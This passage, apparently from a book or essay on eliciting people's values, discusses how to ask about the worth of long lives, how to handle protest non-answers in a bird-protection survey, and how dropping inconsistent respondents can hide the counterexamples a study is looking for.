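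The friend should therefore ask Ruth how likely she thinks she is to receive each amount. He can also avoid promises by describing two complete lives and asking which would be better for her. She can compare a million-year life with a shorter one without believing that anyone could give her a million years.

Some people reject a scenario. About 8 per cent of the shoppers in the bird study offered nothing for reasons that Desvousges and colleagues classed as protests, such as doubting that the nets would work, and another 17 per cent gave no number. Excluding such people makes sense if they were objecting to the survey. But if the friend excludes everyone who won't name an amount, he will also exclude those who think no amount would be enough.

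Bleichrodt and colleagues left out two students who were unwilling to make some of the trades and seven whose choices implied that they didn't always prefer more years of life to fewer. They had to, because their consistency test works only for people who prefer more years. In a test of whether more is always better, those seven students would be the counterexamples.
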